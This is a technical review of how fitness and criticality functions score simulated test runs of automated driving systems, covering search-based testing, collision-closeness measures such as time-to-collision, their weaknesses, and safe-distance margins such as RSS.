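# Fitness and criticality functions for scenario-based testing of automated driving

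## Scenarios, fitness functions and criticality functions

Scenario-based testing checks automated driving systems, the sensors and software that drive a car with little or no human help. Testers place the system in chosen traffic situations, usually in a simulator, and record what it does. Relying on public road driving instead would take far too long. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, cite an estimate that it would take more than 11 billion miles to be 95% confident that a system is 20% safer than the average human driver. The dangerous situations that testers most need are also rare in ordinary traffic. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts at nine companies in six countries, who described scenario-based testing as a widely used way to evaluate driving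 behaviour.

A simulator can run only as many scenarios as the budget allows, so the testing tool has to choose which ones to try and which results to report to engineers. A fitness function scores each run, and a search algorithm uses the scores to rank runs and choose what to try next. A criticality function classifies each run as critical or not, and the tool reports the critical ones. Engineers mostly write both functions by hand, with new ones for each kind of traffic situation.

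### From a traffic situation to a test case

Testers start from a scenario type, a situation people can recognise and name, such as a cut-in (another car moves into the lane just ahead) or an unprotected left turn. They turn it into a parameterized scenario by giving some values, typically speeds, gaps and timings, a range. Fixing every value produces a test case that is ready to run. Zhong and colleagues illustrate the steps with a car that drives fast on a straight road, then one that drives at between 10 and 20 m/s, then one that drives at 15 m/s. Many authors call these levels functional, logical and concrete scenarios. These terms come from the PEGASUS research project. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) adds a fourth level, the abstract scenario, between functional and logical.

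The parameter ranges define a space of test cases that grows quickly with the number of parameters. Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2019), in *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe a highway scenario in which the car under test pulls away from standstill, closes on a slower car and moves to the middle lane, while another car moves into the same lane behind it. Each of three other cars has a starting position (0 to 300 m), a starting time (0 to 3 s) and a target speed (80 to 140 km/h), and one of them has a time for its lane change (6 to 13 s). With five values for each of these ten parameters, there would be almost ten million test cases, which would take a single machine more than nine years at thirty seconds a run. Testers would learn nothing from most of those runs, for example because the car under test never changes lanes in some of them.

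The system under test may be a complete driving system or a single function such as automatic emergency braking, and the vehicle it controls is called the ego vehicle. A test case fixes the road, the starting positions and what the other road users do, but not what the ego vehicle does, which is what the testers want to find out. Testers therefore cannot know before the run whether a test case will be revealing. Hauer and Holzmüller (2019), in *Szenario-Optimierung für die Absicherung von automatisierten und autonomen Fahrsystemen*, point out that a test case that exposed a fault in one system can be useless for a slightly different one. They advise testers to keep a list of parameterized scenarios, each with its fitness function, instead of the usual list of fixed test cases.

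### The search loop

The search algorithm starts from a first batch of test cases, which may be random, written by experts or reused from earlier tests. The simulator runs each one and returns a trace, a record of every road user's position and speed at each time step. The fitness function turns each trace into one or more numbers, which the algorithm uses to propose a better batch. The search repeats these steps until it reaches a set number of rounds, runs out of computing time or stops finding better test cases.

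*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler et al., 2026) proposes test cases with a genetic algorithm, a common choice for this step. The algorithm picks good test cases as parents, combines their values (such as the ego speed from one and the pedestrian's distance from another), slightly changes some values at random and keeps the best of the results. In the paper's pedestrian scenario, each batch held 20 test cases and the search had a three-hour budget. When every test case ran in the detailed simulator CARLA, at about thirty seconds each, the budget allowed 360 runs on average, or about eighteen rounds. With so few runs, a poor fitness function can easily waste the budget.

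A search that runs out of time may also not have found the worst case. Hauer and Holzmüller want to argue that if the worst case is harmless, the system is safe throughout the parameterized scenario. This inference holds only if the search has found the true worst case and the fitness function has ranked it correctly. They concede that testing can never guarantee the absence of faults.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, put the whole set-up into one definition. A search-based test is a tuple $(T, D, F, O)$:

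- $T$ is the system under test.
- $D \subseteq \mathbb{R}^n$ is the search space. A point $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ in it is a test case with $n$ parameter values.
- $F$ maps each test case to a vector of $m$ fitness values, $F(x) = (f_1(x), \ldots, f_m(x))$.
- $O$, the oracle, maps that vector to a verdict, pass or fail.

One example is a lane-keeping system. The test case is a road, the fitness value is the largest distance between the car and the centre line, and the oracle returns a fail when that distance exceeds a threshold.

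The oracle serves as the criticality function, and in this definition its only input is the fitness vector, so anything the fitness functions don't measure, such as the ego vehicle's speed, cannot affect the verdict. Fitness and criticality functions still need to be separate. A yes-or-no label gives a search algorithm little guidance, because a car that misses a pedestrian by ten metres and one that misses by ten centimetres both get "no collision". A fitness ranking alone doesn't show whether any run was critical, because some run always ranks first, even when nothing went wrong in any of them.

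### OpenSBT's pedestrian

OpenSBT is an open-source framework that connects simulators, search algorithms and user-written fitness functions. In *OpenSBT*, Sorokin, Munaro and colleagues (2023) demonstrate it on automatic emergency braking. The ego vehicle drives along a straight road, and a pedestrian who is initially hidden from it starts to cross in front of it. Three parameters vary: the pedestrian's walking speed (0.5 to 3 m/s), the ego vehicle's speed (1 to 22 m/s) and the distance between the two when the pedestrian sets off (0 to 60 m). The ranges are chosen so that collisions can happen.

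The search minimises $F_1$, the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and the pedestrian during the run, and maximises $F_2$, the ego vehicle's speed at the moment of smallest distance. (If an algorithm only minimises, the tester puts a minus sign in front of $F_2$.) The criticality function returns true when $F_1 = 0$ and $F_2 > 0$, meaning that the car touched the pedestrian while still moving. The speed condition excludes cases where the car had already stopped when the pedestrian walked into it. $F_2$ also helps rank collisions by severity, since $F_1$ is 0 for all of them.

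Runs are easy to rank on one objective, but ranking them on several requires a definition of "better". One option is to combine the objectives into a single score. *SafePlanner* (2026) uses a weighted sum of the ego vehicle's average distance to another vehicle, its offset from the lane centre and its heading error. Someone has to choose the weights, and poor lane-keeping can make up for a comfortable distance in the sum. Averaging the distance over the whole run also makes a brief, very close pass count for less.

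The other option keeps the objectives apart and compares runs by dominance. One run dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The runs that no other run dominates form the Pareto front. Suppose a search on the pedestrian scenario has produced five runs:

| Run | Smallest distance (m) | Speed at that moment (m/s) | On the Pareto front? | Critical? |
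|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | no, B dominates it | yes |
| B | 0 | 8 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.4 | 12 | yes | no |
| D | 1.5 | 10 | no, C dominates it | no |
| E | 3 | 15 | yes | no |

C and E are on the front although the car missed the pedestrian, and A is off it although the car hit someone. Sorokin, Munaro and colleagues built a separate criticality function into OpenSBT because a Pareto-optimal run need not be a failure. In their pedestrian example, every collision has a smallest distance of 0, so the fastest collision dominates all the slower ones and only it can stay on the front, however many collisions the search finds.

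Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, argue that an algorithm that converges on the Pareto front cannot cover the area defined by a rule such as "closer than 1 m and faster than 1 m/s", because the front is only a line in the plane of the two objectives. They tested this on an automated valet parking system and a program that recognises handwritten digits. NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm that most of these studies use, covered the failing inputs no better than random testing. Coverage is a demanding criterion, though, and tools that keep every run, such as OpenSBT and SimFusion, also report the critical runs they found on the way to the front.

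In practice, ranking and labelling are not always separate. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (Sorokin and Kerscher, 2024) changes the selection step of its algorithm to rank failing test cases ahead of all others. Changing the threshold in such an algorithm affects both where it searches and which test cases it reports as failing.

Researchers do use different thresholds, even for a pedestrian crossing in front of a car. OpenSBT's example requires contact for a failure. In SimFusion, a run fails if the car comes within 1 m of the pedestrian while moving. Sorokin and Kerscher used an industrial partner's requirement that a self-parking car keep 0.8 m from other objects whenever it moves. Run C is harmless under the OpenSBT rule but a failure under the other two. Some of this variation is reasonable, since a parking car that never exceeds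 3 m/s may need its own rule. But coding a requirement by hand can introduce subtle errors. Sorokin and Kerscher's coded rule compares 0.8 with an adapted distance value that approaches 0 far away and reaches 1 at contact, so the 0.8 in the rule may not correspond to the required 0.8 m.

### Why engineers write the functions by hand

Sorokin, Munaro and colleagues explain that users have to define fitness and criticality functions because these are specific to the domain and the scenario. For example, the distance to a pedestrian is meaningless on an empty road. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), which uses OpenSBT for lane-keeping tests, has four objectives: the average and the largest distance from the lane centre, the time to failure, and an indicator for timeouts and unfinished runs. The three fitness functions in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reward frequent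 interactions between vehicles, interactions unlike those in earlier tests, and a small number of vehicles, but none of them measures danger.

OpenSBT includes some ready-made functions, such as time-to-collision, the time until two road users collide if both continue as predicted. For other functions, OpenSBT refers users to three guidelines. Hauer and colleagues provide templates for building fitness functions. *Fitness Function Templates for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems in Intersection Scenarios* (Kolb, Hauer and Pretschner, 2021) does the same for intersections. The third is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for minimum safe distances that Mobileye researchers proposed in 2017.

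In 2003 Oliver Bühler and Joachim Wegener published tests of an automated parking system in which an evolutionary algorithm searched for the test cases. *Automatic Testing of an Autonomous Parking System Using Evolutionary Computation* (Bühler and Wegener, 2004) compared two fitness functions for this system, one based on distance and one on area, and the search converged faster with the area criterion. They later tested a brake assistant, and *Evolutionary functional testing* (Bühler and Wegener, 2008) also compared the approach with manual and random test selection. Later researchers worked mainly on the algorithms. From 2016 they trained models to speed up the search, and in 2018 they added decision trees from which engineers can learn about the search space.

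Hauer and colleagues objected in 2019 that all these authors had either taken the fitness function as given or devised one ad hoc. They accepted this as a successful first step for systems that mostly react, such as emergency braking. A car that decides for itself when to change lanes or overtake meets far more scenario types, and each needs its own fitness function. If an engineer gets one wrong, the search misses the good test cases and the system may look safer than it is.

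Industry has still not settled on a standard. In interviews by Song, Gao and colleagues, companies reported using requirements, measures, benchmarks and engineering judgement to decide whether testing is sufficient, with no universal threshold. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) collected twelve open questions from practitioners at one carmaker, including how to define scenario-based testing systematically. Of the 17 studies it then selected for the two most pressing questions, 16 propose ways to generate critical scenarios. Each of these methods requires someone to decide beforehand what counts as critical.

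People disagree about what fitness and criticality functions should measure because they disagree about what makes a test good. Suppose a pedestrian steps out five metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 15 m/s. The vehicle brakes immediately and as hard as it can, but still hits the pedestrian at about 12 m/s. In another run, the ego vehicle passes a pedestrian at 8 m/s with 30 cm to spare and never brakes, because its sensors missed the pedestrian. OpenSBT's two objectives rank the collision above the near miss, and its criticality function classifies only the collision as critical. An engineer looking for faults would probably rather see the near miss. Hauer and Holzmüller warned early on that a system can behave correctly in a critical scenario and wrongly in an uncritical one, so high criticality does not by itself make a good test.

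## Scoring a test by how close it came to a collision

One long-established approach counts a test as good if two road users collided or nearly did. Traffic researchers judged situations this way long before there were automated cars to test. Crashes at any single junction are too rare to learn much from, so they counted traffic conflicts instead, which are situations where two road users risk colliding if neither changes speed or direction. General Motors popularised the idea in 1968, according to *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022), a review of the measures that grew out of it. Testers of automated vehicles adopted many of these measures. *AuthSim* (2025), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, lists time-to-collision, time-to-brake and required deceleration as the three traditional objectives in its field.

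### The case for closeness

Closeness measures need nothing from inside the system under test, so an engineer can score two competing systems with the same function. Most need only positions, speeds and vehicle sizes at each time step, which the simulator's trace already contains.

These measures are also quick to compute. Lin and Althoff (2023) timed the time-to-collision calculation in *CommonRoad-CriMe*, an open-source toolbox of criticality measures, at 1.8 milliseconds per pair of vehicles on a laptop. A twenty-second run recorded ten times a second has 200 scenes, so scoring one pair would take about 0.4 seconds, while the simulation itself may take thirty seconds.

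The results are easy to explain. A manager, judge or regulator can understand "the car passed the pedestrian with 40 cm to spare at 30 km/h." People can also agree on this measurement without agreeing on what the car should have done. A rule about safe following distances, by contrast, requires assumptions about how fast a driver reacts and how hard each car can brake, and experts disagree about those numbers.

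### Six measures and their blind spots

A scene from Lin and Althoff's paper illustrates the formulas. On a rural road, the ego vehicle follows a slower vehicle 22.16 m ahead. The published values imply speeds of about 15.8 m/s for the ego vehicle and 9.8 m/s for the vehicle ahead. Below, $d$ is the gap, $v_e$ the ego speed, $\Delta v$ the closing speed (ego speed minus the other's speed) and $b_{\max}$ the ego vehicle's maximum deceleration.

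| Measure | Formula | Unit | More dangerous when | Value in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | $d$ | m | smaller | 22.16 |
| Headway | $d / v_e$ | s | smaller | 1.40 |
| Time-to-collision (TTC) | $d / \Delta v$ | s | smaller | 3.70 |
| Required deceleration | $\Delta v^2 / (2d)$ | m/s² | larger | 0.81 |
| Brake threat number | $\Delta v^2 / (2d\,b_{\max})$ | none | larger | 0.07 |
| Post-encroachment time | second road user's entry time minus first one's exit time | s | smaller | does not apply |

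Distance is the simplest measure, but it ignores speed. As Hauer and colleagues point out, safe gaps are smaller at low speed, so a search for the smallest distance may return a car moving safely through slow traffic. *An Application of Scenario Exploration to Find New Scenarios* (Schütt, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) measures distance between the road users' centres of mass. These are still some way apart when the vehicles touch, so a rule that reports a collision at distance zero would never report one.

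Headway is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now. (Some authors call the gap itself the headway and this quantity the time headway.) Several countries use it in their advice to drivers and as a threshold for fines. It does not depend on the speed of the vehicle in front, so a 20 m gap at 20 m/s gives a headway of 1 s whether that vehicle is also moving at 20 m/s or standing still.

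TTC has the opposite weakness. Two cars driving 6 m apart at 30 m/s have a headway of 0.2 s, but their closing speed is zero, so their TTC is infinite. *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) uses a case like this to argue that TTC is unsuitable as the only measure. Lin and Althoff make a similar point about their rural scene. A TTC of 3.70 s suggests little danger unless the vehicle ahead brakes hard, but they consider the risk high at that gap.

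The required deceleration is the constant braking $b$ that lets the ego vehicle lose its closing speed $\Delta v$ within the gap $d$. Braking at $b$ uses up $\Delta v^2/(2b)$ metres of the gap, and setting that equal to $d$ gives the formula in the table. If the vehicle ahead is also braking, its deceleration is added. Lin and Althoff record the quantity as a negative acceleration, −0.81 m/s², so a tester who uses their code has to minimise it rather than maximise it.

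Required deceleration also distinguishes situations that score the same in a search that minimises TTC. It equals $\Delta v / (2\,\mathrm{TTC})$, so the same TTC calls for much harder braking at high speed. At a TTC of 2 s, the slowest car in OpenSBT's pedestrian scenario (1 m/s) would have to brake at 0.25 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice, and the fastest (22 m/s) at 5.5 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

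The brake threat number divides the required deceleration by the braking available, so a value of 1 or more means that braking alone cannot prevent the collision if the other road user moves as predicted. For the pedestrian who steps out five metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, the required deceleration is 22.5 m/s², so the brake threat number is 2.8 if the car can brake at 8 m/s². Calculating it also requires an assumption about how much grip the road offers. Steering may still help when braking cannot.

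Post-encroachment time suits road users whose paths cross. It is the time between one road user leaving the patch of road that both will cover and the other entering it. If a pedestrian leaves the patch at 4.0 s and a car enters it at 4.8 s, the value is 0.8 s. Schütt and colleagues cite a threshold of 1.5 s from 1978, below which a run counts as critical. The measure has no value if the car stops and never enters the patch. It also gives the same 0.8 s whether the car braked hard to leave that gap or arrived then by chance.

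### The lane-keeping counterpart

For lane-keeping systems, testers measure closeness to the edge of the lane instead. Moghadam, Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study*, generated roads to make a simulated car leave its lane. Their search minimises

$$f = \frac{\text{lane width}}{2} - \text{distance of the car from the lane centre},$$

using the largest distance during the run. In a lane 4 m wide, a car that strays 1.2 m from the centre scores 0.8 m, and one that strays 2.3 m scores −0.3 m.

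If the car's position means its midpoint, a score of zero means that about half the car is already over the line. Moghadam and colleagues instead count a failure when the share of the car's area outside the lane exceeds a threshold, which was 85% in one set of experiments and 95% in the other. For a car 1.8 m wide driving parallel to the lane, 95% corresponds to a score of roughly −0.8 m. The search can still use the score, because a lower value always means the car is further out, but an engineer who treats zero as the failure limit would report failures in runs that Moghadam and colleagues counted as passes. The score also doesn't depend on what lies beyond the line, so drifting onto an empty verge scores the same as drifting into oncoming traffic.

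### From one moment to a whole run

Distance, headway, TTC and the two braking measures give a value for every time step, and a fitness function needs one per run. The usual choice is the worst moment, meaning the smallest TTC or the largest required deceleration. Two alternatives for TTC take account of how long the danger lasted. Time exposed TTC is the total time spent at or below a threshold $\tau$, and time integrated TTC also counts how far below it the value fell:

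$$\mathrm{TET} = \int \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{TTC}(t) \le \tau]\,dt, \qquad \mathrm{TIT} = \int \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{TTC}(t) \le \tau]\,(\tau - \mathrm{TTC}(t))\,dt.$$

The bracketed term is 1 while the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the first measure is in seconds and the second is in seconds squared.

Suppose the TTC threshold is 2 s. In one run, another car cuts in sharply and TTC stays at 1.0 s for half a second. In a second run, the ego vehicle closes on a car that keeps speeding up and slowing down, and TTC stays at 1.6 s for five seconds. The cut-in is the better test by minimum TTC, but the second run is better by both time exposed (5 s against 0.5 s) and time integrated (2 s² against 0.5 s²). An engineer who worries about late reactions would probably want the cut-in, and one who worries about habitual tailgating would probably want the second run.

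Exposure measures give zero to every run that stays above the threshold, so they cannot guide a search until it happens to find a run that crosses it. The scores also grow with the length of the run, so Westhofen and colleagues suggest dividing them by its duration. The same construction works for any threshold-based measure. For example, the crash potential index averages over the run the probability that the required deceleration exceeds what the brakes can deliver, given uncertain grip.

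The tester also has to choose which road users to include in the score. When one vehicle is under test, testers commonly take the worst value over all road users. Schütt and colleagues scored only the ego vehicle and the pedestrian in their intersection scenarios and ignored dangerous moments with the car and the truck that were also present. Westhofen and colleagues decline to recommend a best option among the minimum, average, sum and others, and ask for comparative experiments.

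### The prediction inside time-to-collision

TTC describes a collision that has not happened, so computing it requires a model of how the road users will move. Westhofen and colleagues define it as the smallest time $\tilde t \ge 0$ at which the predicted distance between two road users is zero, or infinity if there is no such time. This definition reduces to $d/\Delta v$ when both vehicles drive along the same lane at constant speed. In that setting a faster follower must eventually hit the vehicle ahead, so the prediction almost always gives a finite value.

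Time to collision (TTC) is finite only if two vehicles would collide at constant velocity, which is rarely the case at an intersection. Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 m from the point where two paths cross, another car is 21 m from it on the side road, and both drive at 10 m/s. They arrive after 2.0 s and 2.1 s. In a model that treats each car as a single point, they are never in the same place at the same time, so TTC is infinite, although two real cars would crash. Using the cars' outlines instead of points fixes this case. But if the second car starts 35 m away, it arrives 1.5 s after the first, the outlines also miss each other, and TTC is infinite again. Yet the two would collide if the ego vehicle hesitated for a second and a half before entering the junction, as cars do. Constant velocity is also a poor assumption at junctions because a car about to turn left will neither hold its speed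 nor continue straight.

In Lin and Althoff's second scene, set in an urban area, a simple prediction misses a possible collision. Another vehicle may drift into the ego vehicle's lane, but it is not there yet, so headway and TTC are infinite, and the required deceleration and brake threat number are zero. When the toolbox instead considers every movement the other vehicle could make, a collision becomes possible after 2.25 s, and the ego vehicle has 1.25 s left to start braking.

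Worst-time-to-collision considers more movements than TTC does. It measures how soon a collision could occur if both road users moved in the most dangerous way physically possible. In the rural scene it is 0.80 s, while TTC is 3.70 s. Lin and Althoff note that such worst cases are infrequent in real traffic, which makes it hard to choose an alarm threshold. Predicted encroachment time, another option for crossing paths, assumes constant velocities and compares arrival times. It would be 0.1 s and 1.5 s in the two versions of the junction example, so it ranks them sensibly, whereas a TTC computed for points is infinite in both.

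Predictions also get worse the further ahead they extend. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on forecasting conflicts at intersections with traffic lights, cites a 2024 finding that TTC performed worse when predicting more than about two seconds ahead.

### How a fifth of a degree can erase a danger

Time-to-brake, a metric related to TTC, is the time left in which full braking would still prevent the predicted collision. Lin and Althoff set it to infinity when the prediction contains no collision and to minus infinity when braking can no longer prevent one.

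Suppose an ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and a parked car 30 m ahead juts 10 cm into its predicted path. Braking at 8 m/s² takes about 14 m, so the ego vehicle can drive another 16 m before it must brake, and time-to-brake is about 1.1 s. If its heading turns away by 0.2 degrees, the predicted path moves sideways by just over 10 cm over those 30 m, and the two cars clear each other by half a centimetre. Time-to-brake is then infinite, although the situation on the road has hardly changed.

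*NH-TTC* (2019), a paper on collision avoidance for robots, describes the same jump in TTC, from a finite value for a glancing collision to infinity for a miss, and concludes that methods that follow a function's slope will fail on it. Genetic algorithms can work without a slope, but they need test cases to have different scores. All misses score infinity, so the half-centimetre miss ranks equal to a run in which the two cars were never on the same street. If the first batch contains only misses, the algorithm picks parents at random. Replacing infinity with a large constant makes the arithmetic possible but does not break the ties.

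The jump can also make a safe run look critical. On a bend, a straight-line prediction may put the ego vehicle on a collision course with an oncoming car for a single time step, although both are following their lanes. If the fitness function keeps the minimum over the run, that one step sets the score, and the search then favors scenarios with bends. Lin and Althoff avoid this error by computing the car-following version of TTC along the lane rather than in a straight line.

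A smoother alternative predicts how close the two road users will come and when, whether or not they collide. Westhofen and colleagues list these as the distance of closest encounter and the time to closest encounter. In the parked-car example, the distance goes from zero to half a centimetre, so a slightly worse test case gets a slightly worse score.

Even where TTC is finite, minimising it can produce tests of little use. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), which uses a generative model to steer other vehicles into dangerous situations, notes that minimising TTC directly can send the other vehicle towards the ego vehicle's current position. The resulting collisions are often abrupt or unavoidable, leaving the ego vehicle little chance to react. The paper instead aims the other vehicle at where the ego vehicle is expected to be shortly afterwards.

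### Measures that need no prediction

Much of this trouble comes from using a measure that also has to work inside a moving car, where an emergency braking system must predict what will happen. A tester scores the run after it has ended, with every position recorded, and can calculate the smallest distance, the speed at that moment, the post-encroachment time and the ego vehicle's hardest braking.

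Schütt and colleagues used both kinds of measure in their intersection tests. Gap time is the predicted interval between the ego vehicle and the pedestrian passing the same spot, and post-encroachment time is the interval that actually occurred. In a right-turn scenario where only the pedestrian's starting delay varied, every measure except post-encroachment time stopped changing once the delay exceeded about 1.5 s. Post-encroachment time kept rising, so the search could still use it to move toward critical scenarios, even from runs that were no longer critical.

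Replacing the predicted future with the recorded one would make TTC useless for comparing near misses. In a run without a collision, TTC would be infinite at every moment, so every near miss would get the same score. TTC is informative about near misses only because its prediction turns out to be wrong. Somebody braked or swerved, and TTC reflects how late they did it. The distance of closest encounter still works with the recorded future, because its smallest value over the run is then the smallest distance that actually occurred.

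Measures computed from the recorded test lose some information. A car that brakes from 20 m/s and stops one metre short of a pedestrian has the same minimum distance as one that rolls up gently to the same spot. Adding the hardest braking as a second objective separates these two cases. It is harder to detect a failure when the car never noticed the pedestrian but happened to pass two seconds before the pedestrian crossed, because neither's movements show that anything went wrong.

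### Whether the measures track crashes

Searching for scenarios with a low TTC is useful only if low TTC is related to crashes, and few crashes are recorded well enough to check this. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that police databases hold millions of crashes but little about the seconds before them. It also reports that SHRP 2, a large American naturalistic driving study that recorded volunteers in their own cars, captured one to two thousand crashes over millions of miles. Most of these were minor, and many lack complete recordings.

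Gamerdinger and colleagues turned to simulated crashes instead. They applied the measures to crash scenarios from the DeepAccident dataset and checked, frame by frame, whether each one marked the other vehicle as critical. TTC gave these results:

| TTC threshold | Crashes with at least one marked frame | Share of all frames marked | Mean time from first mark to crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 97.7% | 17.1% | 1.06 s |
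| 2 s | 97.7% | 26.8% | 1.90 s |
| 3 s | 97.7% | 32.1% | 2.34 s |
| 4 s | 97.7% | 34.6% | 2.62 s |

The first column of results is less impressive than it looks, because two road users about to collide at steady speeds must pass through every TTC below one second. The remaining 2.3% of crashes are more informative. They stayed unmarked even at a threshold of 4 s, presumably because the prediction never contained a collision. That threshold also gave only 2.62 s of warning on average, so in many cases the prediction showed a collision only shortly before it happened, which fits the weakness at intersections. The short warning matters less to a tester who scores finished runs than to a braking system that has to act in time.

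The study cannot be used to measure how often TTC raises false alarms, because every scenario in the evaluation ended in a crash. Another measure, time-to-accident, marked 97.6% of frames as critical and ranked among the best, but a rule that marked every frame as critical would have scored 100%. The crashes were also simulated, so they are not evidence about real ones.

Real driving data offer some support for using braking and acceleration measures over TTC. *Acceleration Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment* applies a new measure to recorded everyday traffic and reports higher precision (the share of alarms that were right) and recall (the share of critical situations found) than TTC, though the measure's own designers made the comparison.

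The same value can also mean different things in different situations. In *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection*, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024) note that a 3 s TTC could be dangerous between cars moving fast on a highway but not between cars slowing for an urban junction. A post-encroachment time of 2 s may be risky for crossing cars but is ordinary among cyclists. They estimate from recorded traffic how close road users normally get in a given situation and treat unusually small gaps as conflicts, instead of using a fixed threshold. They trained this measure on lane changes on German highways, tested it on near-crashes from the 100-Car study in the United States, and report that it gave effective warnings for a broad range of conflict types.

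Li and colleagues take this objection furthest, arguing that nobody agrees on what a moderately low TTC, roughly 1.0 to 2.5 s, implies about the chance of a crash, because countless encounters below 1.5 s end safely. The link between counts of low values and counts of crashes varies with the setting, the threshold and the study design. In their view, such measures rank severity reliably but do not give absolute risk. Their position paper interprets existing research and presents no new measurements, but the varying thresholds in Gamerdinger and colleagues' literature review, from 1 to 4 s for TTC alone, are consistent with their argument.

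This objection matters less for fitness functions. Within one parameterized scenario the road and the type of encounter stay the same, so the ranking may well be sound. It is most reliable when the speed range is narrow, because a TTC of 2 s means something very different at 1 m/s than at 22 m/s. The lack of agreement is a serious problem for criticality functions, since raising the limit from 1.5 to 2.5 s can turn a clean test report into a list of failures without any change in the car. Li and colleagues trust the measures only when they approach zero. OpenSBT's contact rule meets that condition but ignores near misses.

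## Scoring a test by its margin to a safe envelope

A fixed TTC threshold does not suit every speed, so a tester may prefer a limit that changes with the situation. Formal safety models provide such limits by defining a safe operating envelope, the set of states in which a system counts as driving safely. For a car following another, the envelope includes every distance above a minimum that rises with speed. The models do not restrict how the system drives inside the envelope.

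Hauer and colleagues used this idea to define a good test as one in which a correct system approaches the limits of the envelope and a faulty one crosses them. A run can meet this definition without a near miss. For example, a car following another at 30 m/s with a gap of 40 m might be unable to stop in time if the car ahead braked hard.

### A score with the threshold built in

Their first template scores a run by its worst moment:

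$$f = \min_t \bigl(d(t) - \mathrm{safeDist}(t)\bigr)$$

At time $t$, $d(t)$ is the distance to the other vehicle and $\mathrm{safeDist}(t)$ is the distance that the envelope requires. The margin is $d(t) - \mathrm{safeDist}(t)$, and the search looks for the test case with the smallest margin.

The sign of $f$ shows whether the car stayed within the safe envelope, because the required distance is already part of the score. If $f$ is zero or more, the car kept at least the required distance at every time step. If $f$ is −3 m, the car was at some moment 3 m too close. The smallest distance alone does not show this, because a safe gap depends on speed. The margin can therefore serve as both the fitness function and the criticality function. Hauer and colleagues also suggest using the smallest margin to compare systems, each in its own worst case, and to support the decision to release one.

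The tester still chooses which part of the run to score. In their highway scenario, Hauer and colleagues take the minimum only from the moment the ego vehicle crosses the lane marking until it is fully in the new lane, so a violation one second later doesn't count. (Other templates make sure that the lane change happens at all.)

### Deriving the RSS distance

The template doesn't specify how to compute the safe distance. One widely used method is RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care. They accept that a car can't rule out every collision, because it can't escape if cars on all sides close in, but it can avoid causing one.

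For one car behind another in the same lane, they consider a bad but foreseeable case. The front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is accelerating. The rear car takes some time to respond, and then brakes less hard than the front car. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops behind the front one. With $v_r$ and $v_f$ for the speeds of the rear and front cars, four distances decide this:

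- During the response time $\rho$, the rear car covers $v_r\rho$ at its current speed.
- If it accelerates at up to $a_{\text{accel}}$ in that time, it covers another $\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2$, and its speed rises to $v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{accel}}$.
- It then brakes at no less than $a_{\text{min}}$, which takes $(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2 / (2a_{\text{min}})$.
- The front car brakes at no more than $a_{\text{max}}$ and so travels at least $v_f^2/(2a_{\text{max}})$ before it stops. This distance counts in the rear car's favour.

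The required gap is the sum of the first three minus the last, or zero if the result is negative:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max}}}\right\}$$

Comparing the stopping points is enough as long as the rear car brakes more weakly than the front car, because once their speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

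Suppose the response time is 1 s, the acceleration 2 m/s², the rear car's minimum braking 4 m/s² and the front car's maximum braking 8 m/s². Distances below are in metres.

| | Both cars at 10 m/s | Both cars at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Response time at current speed | 10 | 30 |
| Acceleration during the response | 1 | 1 |
| Rear car's braking distance | 18 | 128 |
| Front car's braking distance (subtracted) | 6.25 | 56.25 |
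| Safe distance | 22.75 | 102.75 |
| Actual gap | 24 | 40 |
| Margin | +1.25 | −62.75 |

The run with the shorter gap, 24 m, is the safe one, but a search for the smallest distance would select it. TTC is infinite in both cases because in each run the two vehicles travel at the same speed. Headway (2.4 s and 1.3 s) ranks the runs in the same order as RSS, but it grows in proportion to the gap, while braking distances grow with the square of the speed.

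The formula applies to the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car. If a simulator reports the centres of two 4.5 m cars as 24 m apart, the gap is 19.5 m and the margin is −3.25 m. Using the distance between centres would give a margin of +1.25 m.

### Other envelopes

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) presents Nvidia's alternative, which gives every road user a safety procedure. For a car, this means braking firmly to a stop while staying on course. A road user's claimed set is the volume of space and time it could occupy while braking at any strength from this procedure's to the hardest possible. Before two claimed sets intersect, both road users have to apply their procedures or do something at least as good, which prevents collisions if everyone complies.

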